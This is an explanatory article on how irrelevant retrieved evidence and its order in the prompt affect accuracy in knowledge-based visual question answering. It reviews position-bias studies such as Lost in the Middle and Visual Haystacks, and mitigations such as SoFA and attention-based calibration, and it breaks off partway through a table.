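# How irrelevant evidence and its order affect vision-language question answering

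## Retrieved evidence, distractors and order

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. These models describe photographs well, but many questions about a photograph depend on facts it doesn't show, such as when a church was built or which company runs a railway station. Answering such questions is called knowledge-based visual question answering. To do this, systems usually search a text collection and add what they find to the model's prompt.

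Much of what the search returns does not help, and the useful passage, if the search finds it, may appear anywhere in the results. Both the amount of irrelevant material in the prompt and the order of the items can change the model's answer, even though neither affects which answer is correct. Researchers measured these effects first in text-only models and then, from 2024 on, in models that also take images.

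### One question through the pipeline

*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfoSeek, a collection of more than a million questions about photographs. One example shows Dominus Flevit Church and asks, "Which year was this building constructed?" The answer, 1955, does not appear in the photograph. A large model might have memorised the date in training, but relying on this is unreliable. The best model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without any lookup scored 22.1 percent on the automatically generated questions and 10.8 percent on those that people wrote.

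A system that looks up evidence has two components, a retriever and a reader. The retriever searches a collection and returns a ranked list of passages or images. *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey by Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), describes the usual method, in which encoders turn the query and every document into vectors in a shared space and a scoring function measures how close each document is to the query. The reader is a vision-language model that receives the question and the retrieved items and writes the answer.

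Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, ran a typical pipeline of this kind. Their retriever searched about 98,000 passages derived from Wikipedia and returned the 50 best matches for each InfoSeek question. The reader received an instruction to answer with a short phrase, then the image, the question, and a numbered list of passages. Most prompts held ten passages, so k, the number of evidence items in the prompt, was 10. An item's slot is its place in the prompt, counted from 0, so ten passages fill slots 0 to 9. Its rank is its place in the retriever's list, counted from 1.

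The gold item is the passage or image that contains what the reader needs. For the church, it would be a passage that gives the date 1955. Gold labels vary in quality. Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023), in *Encyclopedic VQA*, marked the evidence for each answer in their Wikipedia-derived knowledge base. Liu, Gu and colleagues used a version of InfoSeek in which software selected the gold passages, and they warn that these labels are noisy.

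### Distractors

A distractor is any supplied item that does not help answer the question. Suppose the retriever also returns a passage about an orchid and a passage that gives the construction date of another church by the same architect. Both are distractors, but only the church passage contains a year that the reader could plausibly mistake for the answer.

Experimenters draw random distractors without regard to the question. A hard distractor resembles useful evidence and tends to cause a wrong answer, while a weak one seldom causes one. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a model attempts an answer from the passage alone instead of abstaining, and classes the passage as hard above 0.8 and weak below 0.2. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about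 Abraham Lincoln's date of birth. A passage with the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son is on topic and contains a date, but it doesn't answer the question.

Research on search engines has a similar term, "hard negative", for an irrelevant document that the retriever scores highly. Hard negatives and distractors overlap, but a retriever can give a passage a high score without that passage misleading the model that answers the question.

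*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard negatives with random documents of similar length, using 270 questions about long documents converted to text. The model gpt-5-mini answered 76.3 percent correctly from the source document alone, 74.8 percent with four random documents added, and 70.7 percent with four hard negatives added. Pooled over two and four added documents, the difference between hard negatives and random documents was statistically significant for this model. However, gemini-3.5-flash scored slightly higher with four hard negatives than with four random documents, and grok-4.3 did so with two of each. On this evidence, distractors on a similar topic probably reduce accuracy more than added length alone does, but only by a few points and not in every case.

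### Three ways to fail

A wrong answer about the church can arise in different ways, and overall accuracy lumps them together.

The retriever often misses the gold item. Of the 496 InfoSeek questions in the experiment of Liu, Gu and colleagues, 142 had no gold passage among the top 50, and only 254 had one in the top ten. A prompt containing the top ten passages would thus have lacked the labelled evidence for nearly half of the questions, and reordering the prompt cannot add it. Engineers track this failure with recall@k, which for a single gold item is the share of questions whose gold item is among the first k results.

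The reader may also fail to use the gold item when it is present. For example, the date is in slot 6, but the reader declines to answer or gives a year that appears in none of the passages.

A distractor may also supply the wrong answer. Liu, Gu and colleagues report a case in which the reader was asked who operates Dresden Hauptbahnhof, the city's main railway station, and the gold passage was in the last of ten slots. The reader named an operator of the Munich U-Bahn, taken from the highest-ranked distractor, a passage about Munich. This type of error can occur whether or not the gold item is in the prompt, so it can coincide with a retrieval miss.

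To tell such errors apart, the same researchers checked whether the text of each wrong answer appeared only in the gold passage, only in distractors, in both, or in neither. The check is useful and easy to run, but because it only matches strings, it misses paraphrases and cannot establish that the reader copied an answer from a passage containing the same words.

Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model may already know the fact. A careful experiment therefore adds two reference conditions, one with no gold item and one with only the gold item. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) measured both for a text-only model, which scored 9.1 percent without the gold document and 64.0 percent with only that document, so most of its correct answers must have depended on the document. When the two scores are close, changing the gold item's position can reveal little.

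### Why rank and slot need separating

An ordinary pipeline puts retrieved items into the prompt in rank order, with rank 1 in slot 0, rank 2 in slot 1, and so on. In such a system's logs, accuracy will probably be higher when the gold item is in slot 0, but the cause would be unclear from the logs alone. The reader may make better use of early passages, or the questions whose gold item ranks first may be easier, for example because they involve a well-known building and a clear photograph.

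A distractor's position is also confounded with how misleading it is. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of a retriever's list were on average more distracting than those further down. If readers often take wrong answers from slot 0, the cause could be the slot itself or the misleading passage that usually fills it. When the image comes before the passages, as in the main experiments of Liu, Gu and colleagues, slot 0 is also nearest the image, which could be another cause.

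Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, worked out what this does to a reader that learns from ranked lists. Let r(s) be the probability, for the best possible reader, that the item x in slot s is the gold one. If the distractors are independent of one another, then

log r(s) = log π(s) + log [F₁(x) / F₀,ₛ(x)] + constant.

Here π(s) is how often the gold item occupied slot s in training, F₁(x) is how probable item x is as a gold item, and F₀,ₛ(x) is how probable it is as a distractor in slot s. When the gold slot is uniformly random and the distractors are shuffled, only the content of the items matters. When the hardest distractors always come first, the best possible reader gives a plausible-looking passage less weight in slot 0 than in slot 9. When the gold item usually comes first, π(s) is highest for slot 0, which has the opposite effect. So a model may depend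 on position partly because position was informative in its training data.

Their experiments support this for one text-only model, Vicuna-7B. When the gold document came first among 20, the model scored 53.3 percent after fine-tuning on documents in retrieval order and 62.2 percent after fine-tuning on shuffled documents. The two scores were almost the same when the gold document was in the middle.

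To separate rank from slot, the experimenter keeps the question, the gold item and the distractors the same and moves only the gold item from slot to slot. Because each question is compared only with itself, neither its difficulty nor the quality of the retrieval can explain a change in accuracy.

### Accuracy by slot and the shuffle average

A(k,s) is the accuracy when the prompt holds k items and the gold item is in slot s, averaged over the orders of the k − 1 distractors in the remaining slots. Most experiments instead fix one order of the distractors and move the gold item through it. This may make little difference, since mean accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points when Behera and colleagues permuted the distractors for one model on 200 questions.

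The shuffle average is accuracy averaged over random orders of the same items. It has a simple relation to A(k,s). Ten items can stand in 10! orders, about 3.6 million. The gold item is in slot 0 in 9! of them, which is one tenth, and the same goes for every other slot. Within each tenth, the distractors run through all their possible orders. Hence, for any k,

shuffle average = [A(k,0) + A(k,1) + … + A(k,k−1)] / k.

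The formula assumes that the prompt contains exactly one gold item. Slot s is undefined without a gold item, and if there are two, the result may depend on both of their slots.

Averaging removes the advantage that a lucky order gives to one model over another. It also removes the shape of the curve. Take two imaginary models that read three passages:

| Model | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Shuffle average | Order spread |
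|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 45% | 50% | 15 points |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The order spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst gold slot or, in experiments that compare complete orders, between the best and worst complete order. The two versions are not interchangeable because A(k,s) averages over many orders, so the spread between slots can never exceed the spread between all complete orders.

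Models A and B have the same shuffle average, but they would perform differently in use, because the shuffle average weights every gold slot equally and a working retriever places the gold item in some slots more often than others. If the retriever places it in slot 0 for 70 percent of questions, in slot 1 for 20 percent and in slot 2 for 10 percent, model A scores 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45 = 55.5 percent and model B still scores 50. Reversing the list lowers model A's score to 46.5 percent.

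Order can affect answers even when the spread is zero. Model B might answer the same half of the questions correctly in every slot, or a different half each time. The flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes under at least one of the orders tried, distinguishes these cases.

### The text-only origin

The practice of moving one gold item through a prompt became widely known through Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with one Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. A retriever supplied 9, 19 or 29 further passages that were relevant to the question but did not contain the annotated answer. These distractors stood in order of decreasing relevance while the gold document moved. With 20 documents, four of the models scored as follows (the last two columns follow from the five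 slots tested):

| Model | Slot 0 | Slot 4 | Slot 9 | Slot 14 | Slot 19 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 22.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 53.3 | 4.5 |

The result is well known as a U-shaped curve, with high accuracy at both ends and a dip in the middle. Better use of evidence near the start is called primacy, and better use near the end is called recency. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows both. With the evidence at slot 9, it scored below the 56.1 percent it achieved from memory with no documents. Claude-1.3 has a far shallower U, and LongChat-13B shows mostly primacy. These two models are a real example of the imaginary pair above, since their means differ by only 0.2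 points while their spreads differ by a factor of almost four.

Liu, Lin and colleagues thought models might have learned to expect search results in sorted order, so they shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the relevant document came first and rose slightly when it came later, but the U-shaped pattern remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although every model then scored higher.

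Newer text models are much less sensitive to document order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document design with 500 questions per language. In English, the order spread was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, and models that write out long reasoning before answering had even flatter curves. Most models still showed some trace of the U-shaped curve. A spread of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, which could be little more than noise. Li and colleagues also drew their distractors at random instead of taking them from a retriever, which made the task easier than in 2023, so the smaller spreads may not be due to better models alone.

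## Two early image tests: Visual Haystacks and repeated shuffling

In 2024 and 2025, two research groups tested how image order affects models that receive many images at once. One group hid a single useful photograph among irrelevant ones, much as Liu, Lin and colleagues had hidden one Wikipedia paragraph among others. The other group shuffled the images in existing multi-image questions and ran each model again. Newer models have since replaced the models they tested, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but later experiments reuse both designs.

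### How Visual Haystacks works

Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2024) designed *Visual Haystacks* to be harder than the usual test, in which the experimenter overlays a line of text on one frame of a long video and asks the model to repeat it. Models scored almost perfectly on that test, but it mainly measures whether they can read.

The new test uses photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled everyday objects. Each question names an anchor object, which identifies the gold image, and a target object, which the question asks about. The template is "For the image with anchor object, is there target object?" If the anchor is a truck and the target is a dog, the model must find the photograph with the truck and check whether it also shows a dog.

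All the other images are distractors. According to COCO's labels, none of them contains the anchor, so the answer depends on only one image. But some distractors do contain the target. A photograph of a dog on a beach would be a hard distractor for the truck question, because a model that looks for a dog anywhere in the set will wrongly answer yes when the truck photograph has no dog. The design depends on complete labels. If the labellers overlooked a truck in the background of a distractor, the prompt would contain two candidate gold images, and this risk grows with the number of images.

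Wu and colleagues balanced the answers so that guessing, or relying on common sense without looking at the images, scores 50 percent. A language model that received no images scored 49.1 percent. Visual Haystacks has 1,000 questions with one gold image each, and k ranges from 1 to 10,000 images.

### Accuracy falls as images are added

The table gives accuracy in percent for two proprietary models and four other systems. With up to 100 images, the standard deviations are below 1.7 points. A dash means the system could not process that many images.

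| System | k = 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 62.8 | 57.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.3 | – |
| Object detector | 90.2 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| Captions only | 69.3 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 54.3 | – |
| CLIP filter + LLaVA | 85.8 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 52.9 |
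| MIRAGE | 83.2 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 66.0 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 55.7 |

Guessing alone scores 50 percent, so the drop in accuracy understates the decline in performance. If a model answers correctly whenever it finds and understands the gold image, and guesses otherwise, the share of questions it solves without guessing is twice its accuracy minus 100 percent. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, this share drops from 77 percent with one image to 15 percent with 100 images.

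The object detector baseline helps to show where the loss comes from. It runs OWLv2, a model specialised in locating objects, on each image separately, selects the image with the most confident detection of the anchor, and checks that image for the target. Wu and colleagues give it the names of both objects, so it doesn't need to understand language. Its accuracy still falls by 13 points between 1 and 100 images, because each added image is another chance to mistake something else for the anchor. Gemini 1.5 Pro loses 31 points over the same range. So part of the decline reflects a search that becomes harder for any system, and the rest is specific to models that process all the images together. Wu and colleagues did not test prompts of the same length filled with blank images, so their results can't separate the effect of the distractors' content from the effect of prompt length.

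In the captioning baseline, one model describes each photograph without access to the question, and a language model answers from the descriptions. The method is poor because a caption may well omit a small dog, but with 20 images it scored higher than all but one of the open models that still gave usable answers. Wu and colleagues infer that language models handle irrelevant text better than vision-language models handle irrelevant images. The evidence for this is thin, because with 20 images nearly all of these systems scored within seven points of guessing.

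A second version of the test has two or three gold images and asks whether all, or any, of them contain the target. With 100 images, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.0 percent on this version, compared with 57.4 percent when there was one gold image. This version can be easier because a single gold image can be enough to settle the answer, and the model has several chances to find such an image. If one truck picture shows a dog, the answer to the "any" question is yes, and if one lacks a dog, the answer to the "all" question is no.

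### Where the gold image stands

Wu and colleagues also moved the gold image through the sequence. An unfavourable slot reduced performance by up to 25 percent compared with the best one, and the pattern differed between models:

- Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when the gold image was near the beginning, which is primacy.
- GPT-4o did worst in the middle, like the text models in *Lost in the Middle*.
- Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-vision and InternVL2, all open models, did best with the last image when there were at most five. With more images Qwen2-VL switched to favouring the beginning, while the other open models still favoured the end.

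The last image is also the closest to the question, so the open models could prefer it for either reason. Wu and colleagues suspect that training data causes these patterns, but they did not test this. They ran the slot experiment on a subset of only 100 questions, where a score of 65 percent has a standard error of almost 5 points. The largest gaps are therefore probably real, but small bumps in the curves could easily be noise.

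### The MIRAGE filter

If irrelevant images do harm, one remedy is to remove them before the model answers. Wu and colleagues built MIRAGE to do this. It first compresses each image from 576 tokens (the units a model processes) to 32. A small network then uses the question and the compressed image to score the image's relevance from 0 to 1. Only images it classifies as relevant go on to the language model.

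The researchers trained the filter and the language model together. In the filter's training, they gave relevant images five times the weight of irrelevant ones, because a discarded gold image cannot be recovered, whereas a distractor that passes the filter may do no harm. They also shuffled the images in every training example so that position carried no information about relevance. For the first 60 percent of training, the language model received only relevant images. After that, it also received a few distractors.

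MIRAGE scored lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to 20 images and clearly higher with 100. It also beat a simpler filter based on CLIP, a general model for matching images with text, at every set size above one image. But its score fell to 55.7 percent with 1,000 images and 51.7 percent with 10,000, which is no better than guessing. Filtering turns part of the distraction problem into a retrieval problem, and retrieval also fails with thousands of images.

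### Newer models on the same and similar tests

*MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) included Visual Haystacks in a larger benchmark for 46 models. It measured prompt length in tokens rather than images, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those in the table above. Across the benchmark's five search tasks, two of which come from Visual Haystacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 84.7 percent with prompts of about 8,000 tokens to 73.4 percent with about 130,000. GPT-4o's fell from 79.6 to 57.1 percent. On the version of Visual Haystacks with several gold images, even GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models struggled to get above 80 percent with about 22 images, and most models were only slightly better than chance.

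Later work supports the same conclusion. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) includes questions about whether objects exist in sets of images, on which GPT-5 averaged 78.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 75.4 percent. Newer models therefore do better than those of 2024, especially with long prompts, but in these tests they still made many mistakes on questions that are easy for a person looking at one picture.

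*ReToken* (2026) proposes a new way of selecting images from a long prompt and tests it on Visual Haystacks with 50 images. An ideal selector that always keeps the gold image reached 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 72.0 percent for the best real selector. Perfect selection did not remove all the harm, because the model had already processed the gold image after irrelevant images, and its internal representation of the gold image had picked up information from them. Removing the irrelevant images before the model processes anything avoids this.

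### Running a benchmark again with shuffled images

Visual Haystacks requires a purpose-built set of questions. In *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) instead used four existing multi-image benchmarks: BLINK, Mantis-Eval, MuirBench and MIRB. They selected tasks where they judged that image order does not affect the correct answer, tested each model several times with the images reshuffled, and recorded the minimum, mean and maximum accuracy. The mean estimates the shuffle average.

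OpenFlamingo, an open model, scored from about 30 to 38 percent on BLINK across runs. Most open models gave different answers to nearly 30 percent of the questions in their best and worst runs, and GPT-4o did so for about 25 percent. These figures are lower bounds on the flip rate because they leave out answers that changed only in the other runs.

The gap between the minimum and maximum scores tends to widen with more runs, because each run is another chance of an extreme score, so the gap means little without the number of shuffles. If every question gets its own random order, lucky and unlucky orders largely cancel out within a run, so the gap between runs understates how much the score would fall if the relevant image were always in a bad position.

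OpenFlamingo may also have been guessing. Tian and colleagues put random guessing at 39.3 percent on the whole of BLINK, which is higher than even OpenFlamingo's best run on the selected tasks. Random guessing may score differently on those tasks, but much of the model's instability could come from guessing, because a model that guesses can easily switch options when anything in the prompt changes.

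### Accuracy slot by slot

To find out which image positions led to errors, Tian and colleagues built a second task from VQAv2, a large dataset of questions about single photographs. They grouped photographs that share a question, such as how many cats are visible, and asked the model to list one answer per image. They tested groups of 5, 10, 15 and 20 images, with 1,000 examples at each size and four extra shuffles of each example.

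The open models were generally more accurate on later images, while GPT-4o was more accurate on the first and last images than on those in the middle. The effect of position grew with the number of images. With 10 images, OpenFlamingo scored 51.8 percent on the first and 59.7 percent on the last. With 20, it scored 36.8 percent on the first, barely above the 34.5 percent from random guessing, and 50.2 percent on the last.

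Unlike in retrieval, every image in this task is the gold item for one answer and a distractor for the others. The task also confounds an image's position in the input with its answer's position in the output list. The answer about the fifth image must be the fifth entry, so a model that recognises every cat but loses count will get entries wrong. The slot curves therefore combine recognition errors with errors in keeping track of position.

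### Did shuffling change the questions?

Shuffling is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same or the experimenter updates it. Wu and colleagues' questions meet this condition because "the image with a truck" refers to the same photograph in any position. In the list task, the experimenter can move each answer with its image.

Reordering the images is more likely to change the correct answer in the shuffled benchmarks. Tian and colleagues excluded video tasks and others that depend on order, but they kept visual analogy tasks from MIRB. They explain that in analogy tasks the first image is the reference and the model must find its match among the rest. If a shuffle puts a different image first, the reference changes and the original answer may be wrong.

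They also kept the forensic task from BLINK, in which the model must spot a manipulated image. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit-Attention Divergence* that the answer options in that task are phrases such as "the first image". When the images move, the correct option changes too. An experimenter who does not update the answer key will mark a correct answer as wrong, and one who compares only the chosen phrases will count a consistent choice as a flip. Tian and colleagues' description does not show whether they handled this correctly, so some of the reported inconsistency could be an artefact. A later audit of 18 models used a formal screen to catch questions that name positions.

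### Mixing two kinds of attention

Tian and colleagues traced the slot differences to attention, which a model uses to update its representation of each token with information from other tokens. Most language models use causal attention, which limits this information to earlier tokens. In a series of images, the last image's representation can therefore include information from all the others, while the first image's includes none.

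They tried two replacements. In isolated attention, no image draws on any other. In bidirectional attention, each image draws on all the others. Both made accuracy more even across slots, but both also lowered it, probably because the models had never worked this way in training. Their method, SoFA (short for Soft Attention), is a compromise:

attention mask = (1 − σ) × causal mask + σ × bidirectional mask

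The mask determines which tokens can attend to which others. At σ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at σ = 1 attention between images is fully bidirectional. Text keeps its causal attention, and the mixture applies only in every second layer. The method needs no retraining, but the user needs 32 labelled examples per task to choose σ.

The results on the selected BLINK tasks, in percent, are typical:

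| Model | Minimum | Mean | Maximum | Answers differing between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 43.3 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 41.6 |
| Idefics2 + SoFA | 47.2 | 48.6 | 49.1 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 49.3 | 52.4 | 55.4 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave + SoFA | 53.2 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 11.2 |

In the first row, Idefics2's best and worst runs were only 5.4 points apart, yet more than 40 percent of its answers differed between them. Most of these changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

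With the benchmarks in their original order, SoFA raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average but slightly lowered two scores. Some of this gain may come from choosing σ separately for each task with labelled examples, an advantage the unmodified models lacked. In a test of long prompts, the largest gain came at 100 images, where mean accuracy rose from 49.2 to 55.1 percent. Tian and colleagues call this test Visual Haystacks in their text but name a different test in the table's caption. If it was Visual Haystacks, the unmodified models did no better than chance, and SoFA brought them only slightly above it.

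### Attention-guided calibration

Xian and colleagues tested a simpler skill. The model receives a caption and several numbered photographs and must give the number of the one that fits the caption. They took 1,000 examples from COCO, presented each in five random orders, and reported both mean accuracy and the share of examples in which the model chose the same photograph every time. The distractors were random photographs in one setting and hard distractors, chosen for their visual similarity to the correct photograph, in the other.

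The gold image's slot had a very large effect on accuracy. With eight random images, LLaVA-OneVision-8B chose slot 6 in 49 percent of cases and never chose slot 3. Its accuracy was about 99 percent when the gold image was in slot 6 and zero when it was in slot 3. Its average accuracy over shuffles was 31.6 percent, far from both figures. Telling the models that the images had been shuffled and that they should ignore the order did not help, and with four random images it lowered the accuracy of all three models tested.

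Part of this bias may come from the answers rather than the images. Slot 6 holds the seventh image, so a model that tends to output "7" will appear to perform best on that image. The bias persisted when Xian and colleagues replaced the numbers with letters, Roman numerals or words, but these labels also indicate places in a sequence. Visual Haystacks avoids the problem because its answers are yes or no in every slot.

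The models often seemed to have located the gold image. Attention from the end of the prompt tended to concentrate on it even when the output named another image. Xian and colleagues used this mismatch between attention and output to correct the answers.

They start with five example questions and rotate the images so that the gold image appears in each slot. This gives P(j | i), the average probability that the model chooses slot j when the gold image is in slot i. They assume that recognising the gold image multiplies the probability of choosing it by a constant factor, and divide that factor out to get B(j | i), an estimate of the slot bias alone.

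For a new question the gold slot is unknown, so the method estimates it from attention. It measures the attention on each image in the two layers where images receive the most, and corrects for the amount that each slot usually receives. The result is a weight π(i) for each slot, which is high if the gold image is probably there. If P(j) is the model's original probability for slot j, the corrected score is

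log C(j) = log P(j) − log Σᵢ π(i) B(j | i).

The new answer is the slot with the highest C. The table shows accuracy in percent for LLaVA-OneVision-8B. "Attention only" ignores the model's output and picks the slot with the highest π. "Averaged rotations" runs the model once for each rotation of the images and averages its scores for each photograph before choosing.

| Distractors | Unmodified | SoFA | Attention only | Calibration | Averaged rotations |
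|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 67.5 | 59.7 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| 7 random | 31.6 | 32.2 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| 3 similar | 49.6 | 43.3 | 64.4 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| 7 similar | 24.9 | 25.3 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 60.2 |

The attention-only version gave most of the improvement. Averaging over rotations did about as well as calibration but needed four or eight runs per question. With three random distractors, the unmodified model averaged 67.5 percent over random orders (first column), but combining its outputs across rotations before choosing an answer gave 99.0 percent (last column). A model can therefore have a low shuffle average even when its combined outputs contain nearly all the information needed to choose the right answer.

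Calibration removed most of the order effect but did not help the model distinguish similar images, such as two motorcycles. After calibration, accuracy was 55.3 percent with seven similar distractors and 94.9 percent with seven random ones.

SoFA's poor result here may not be a fair measure of the method. Xian and colleagues describe SoFA as replacing causal attention with bidirectional attention, which corresponds to σ = 1. Tian and colleagues had already found that this setting gave little or no benefit, and recommended mixing the two kinds of attention.

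Calibration requires access to the model's internal attention, which companies do not offer for proprietary models, and it works only when the answer is one of a fixed set of options. Its benefit also varies greatly between tasks. On one forgery-detection task, it raised LLaVA-OneVision-8B's accuracy from 35.0 to 87.4 percent, so most of the model's errors there came from position bias. On BLINK's forensic task, it raised accuracy only from 24.4 to 30.9 percent, and attention alone did little better than the unmodified model.

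## Moving the relevant item among texts, charts and mixed documents

The prompts in the two early image tests contained only images and the question. A retriever may also return paragraphs, charts, or pages that combine a figure with text. Yao, Liu and colleagues (*Who is in the Spotlight*, 2025) moved one relevant item through short prompts of each kind. They concluded that accuracy follows a U-shaped curve across positions, that combining text and images makes models more sensitive to order, and that this sensitivity grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Their tables only partly support these conclusions.

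### One gold item and two distractors

Each prompt in the main experiment held three items (k = 3). The text questions came from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages, and the two distractors were passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The chart questions came from ChartQA. One question is about the youth unemployment rate in Lebanon in 2020, and its prompt contains charts for Lebanon, Sweden and Idaho. For mixed documents, Yao and colleagues used VEGA, in which each item pairs an image with a paragraph, and chose two unrelated pairs at random as distractors.

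The table gives accuracy in percent for the three open models and GPT-4o with the gold item in slot 0, 1 or 2. Each figure is the average of ten randomised runs, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

| Evidence | Model | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Mean | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 53.21 | 49.63 | 50.75 | 51.20 | 3.58 |
| Text | Qwen2-VL-7B | 41.82 | 38.10 | 38.82 | 39.58 | 3.72 |
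| Text | Llama-3.2-11B | 31.99 | 29.92 | 30.95 | 30.95 | 2.07 |
| Text | GPT-4o | 50.83 | 45.13 | 46.79 | 47.58 | 5.70 |
| Charts | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 59.11 | 55.06 | 55.93 | 56.70 | 4.05 |
| Charts | Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.59 | 47.90 | 51.14 | 49.21 | 3.24 |
| Charts | Llama-3.2-11B | 22.56 | 21.03 | 20.19 | 21.26 | 2.37 |
| Charts | GPT-4o | 73.33 | 70.59 | 81.25 | 75.06 | 10.66 |
| Mixed | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 50.57 | 45.99 | 46.71 | 47.76 | 4.58 |
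| Mixed | Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.91 | 35.44 | 39.23 | 37.86 | 3.79 |
| Mixed | Llama-3.2-11B | 24.96 | 22.72 | 22.02 | 23.23 | 2.94 |
| Mixed | GPT-4o | 75.57 | 70.21 | 74.62 | 73.47 | 5.36 |

The last column is the position sensitivity index, in percentage points. Yao and colleagues define it as

PSIₚ = mean of the p highest slot accuracies − mean of the p lowest slot accuracies.

With p = 1, the index is the order spread between gold slots, or the best slot's score minus the worst's. On charts, GPT-4o scores highest with the gold item in the last slot (0.8125) and lowest with it in the middle (0.7059), so the index is 0.1066, or 10.66 points. A larger p would make the index depend less on two extreme slots, but all the published three-slot values correspond to p = 1.

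### Is the curve a U?

In ten of the twelve rows, accuracy is lowest when the relevant item is in the middle slot. The exceptions are Llama-3.2 on charts and on mixed documents, where accuracy falls steadily as the item moves from the first slot to the last. Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe the U-shape as stable across all three kinds of evidence.

Three slots are also too few to show much of a curve. MiniCPM lost between 3.6 and 4.6 points when the gold item moved from the first slot to the middle, and regained only about one point when it moved to the end, so the effect is mostly primacy. GPT-4o showed the reverse on charts, scoring almost 8 points higher with the gold chart last than with it first. Both results count as a U, but an engineer would put the best evidence first for MiniCPM and last for GPT-4o on charts.

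The conference version of the paper adds five models, including Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and reports a U-shaped pattern on charts for all of them. This is weak evidence because the paper gives no scores for these models, and its limitations section still lists Claude 3 as a subject for future work.

Some of the gold labels may also be wrong. In one of the paper's illustrations, the question is what day President Obama declared the Iraq war over, and the answer is given as 14 December 2011. A second illustration has nearly the same question, but its gold item is a passage dated 21 October 2011. In one of its distractors, the president makes the announcement "on Friday", and 21 October 2011 was a Friday. A model that used this distractor could get the right answer from the wrong slot. If such cases are common in the text set, they would make the order effect look smaller than it is.

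Yao and colleagues also looked for the U-shaped pattern in the attention of Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2. In the 14th layer of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer, attention to the gold chart was strongest when the chart came first, weaker when it came last, and weakest when it was in the middle. Neither model's chart accuracy followed that order. Qwen2-VL was most accurate with the gold chart last, and Llama-3.2 was least accurate with it there. Xian and colleagues found a similar mismatch between attention and answers.

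### Do mixed documents make order matter more?

The index is higher on mixed documents than on text for all three open models, but only by 0.07 points for Qwen2-VL and about one point for the other two. GPT-4o's index on mixed documents is slightly lower than on text and half as high as on charts. The claim that combining text and images amplifies the order effect is therefore supported by only two small increases.

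The paper's text also describes Llama-3.2 as especially sensitive on mixed documents, with an index of about 0.045, but the table gives 0.0294, the lowest of the four models. The description is more accurate in relative terms. When the gold item moved from its best slot to its worst, Llama-3.2 lost 12 percent of its correct answers, compared with 7 percent for GPT-4o. The index is in percentage points, which makes weak models look robust because they have few correct answers to lose. Llama-3.2 answers few of these questions correctly in any slot.

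Even a clear difference between the rows would be hard to interpret, because each kind of evidence uses a different dataset. MS MARCO, ChartQA and VEGA differ in their questions, their answers and how a model must find those answers. Their distractors also differ: MS MARCO's were on the same topic as the question, while VEGA's were random. GPT-4o averaged 48 percent on the text questions and 75 percent on the charts, which indicates that the tasks are not equally hard. If order affects its accuracy more with charts, the cause could be the images, the need to read exact values, or the similarity of the competing charts.

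To isolate the effect of an image, an experimenter has to keep the same questions and change only whether the image is present. Liu and colleagues did this in *Lost at the End* by removing the question's photograph and leaving the passages unchanged.

### Growth with the number of items

Yao and colleagues then increased the number of charts in the prompt to 20 and moved the gold chart through every position. The table gives the index in percentage points. The last column is for a hypothetical model that is unaffected by order.

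| k | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-4o | Noise alone (standard deviations) |
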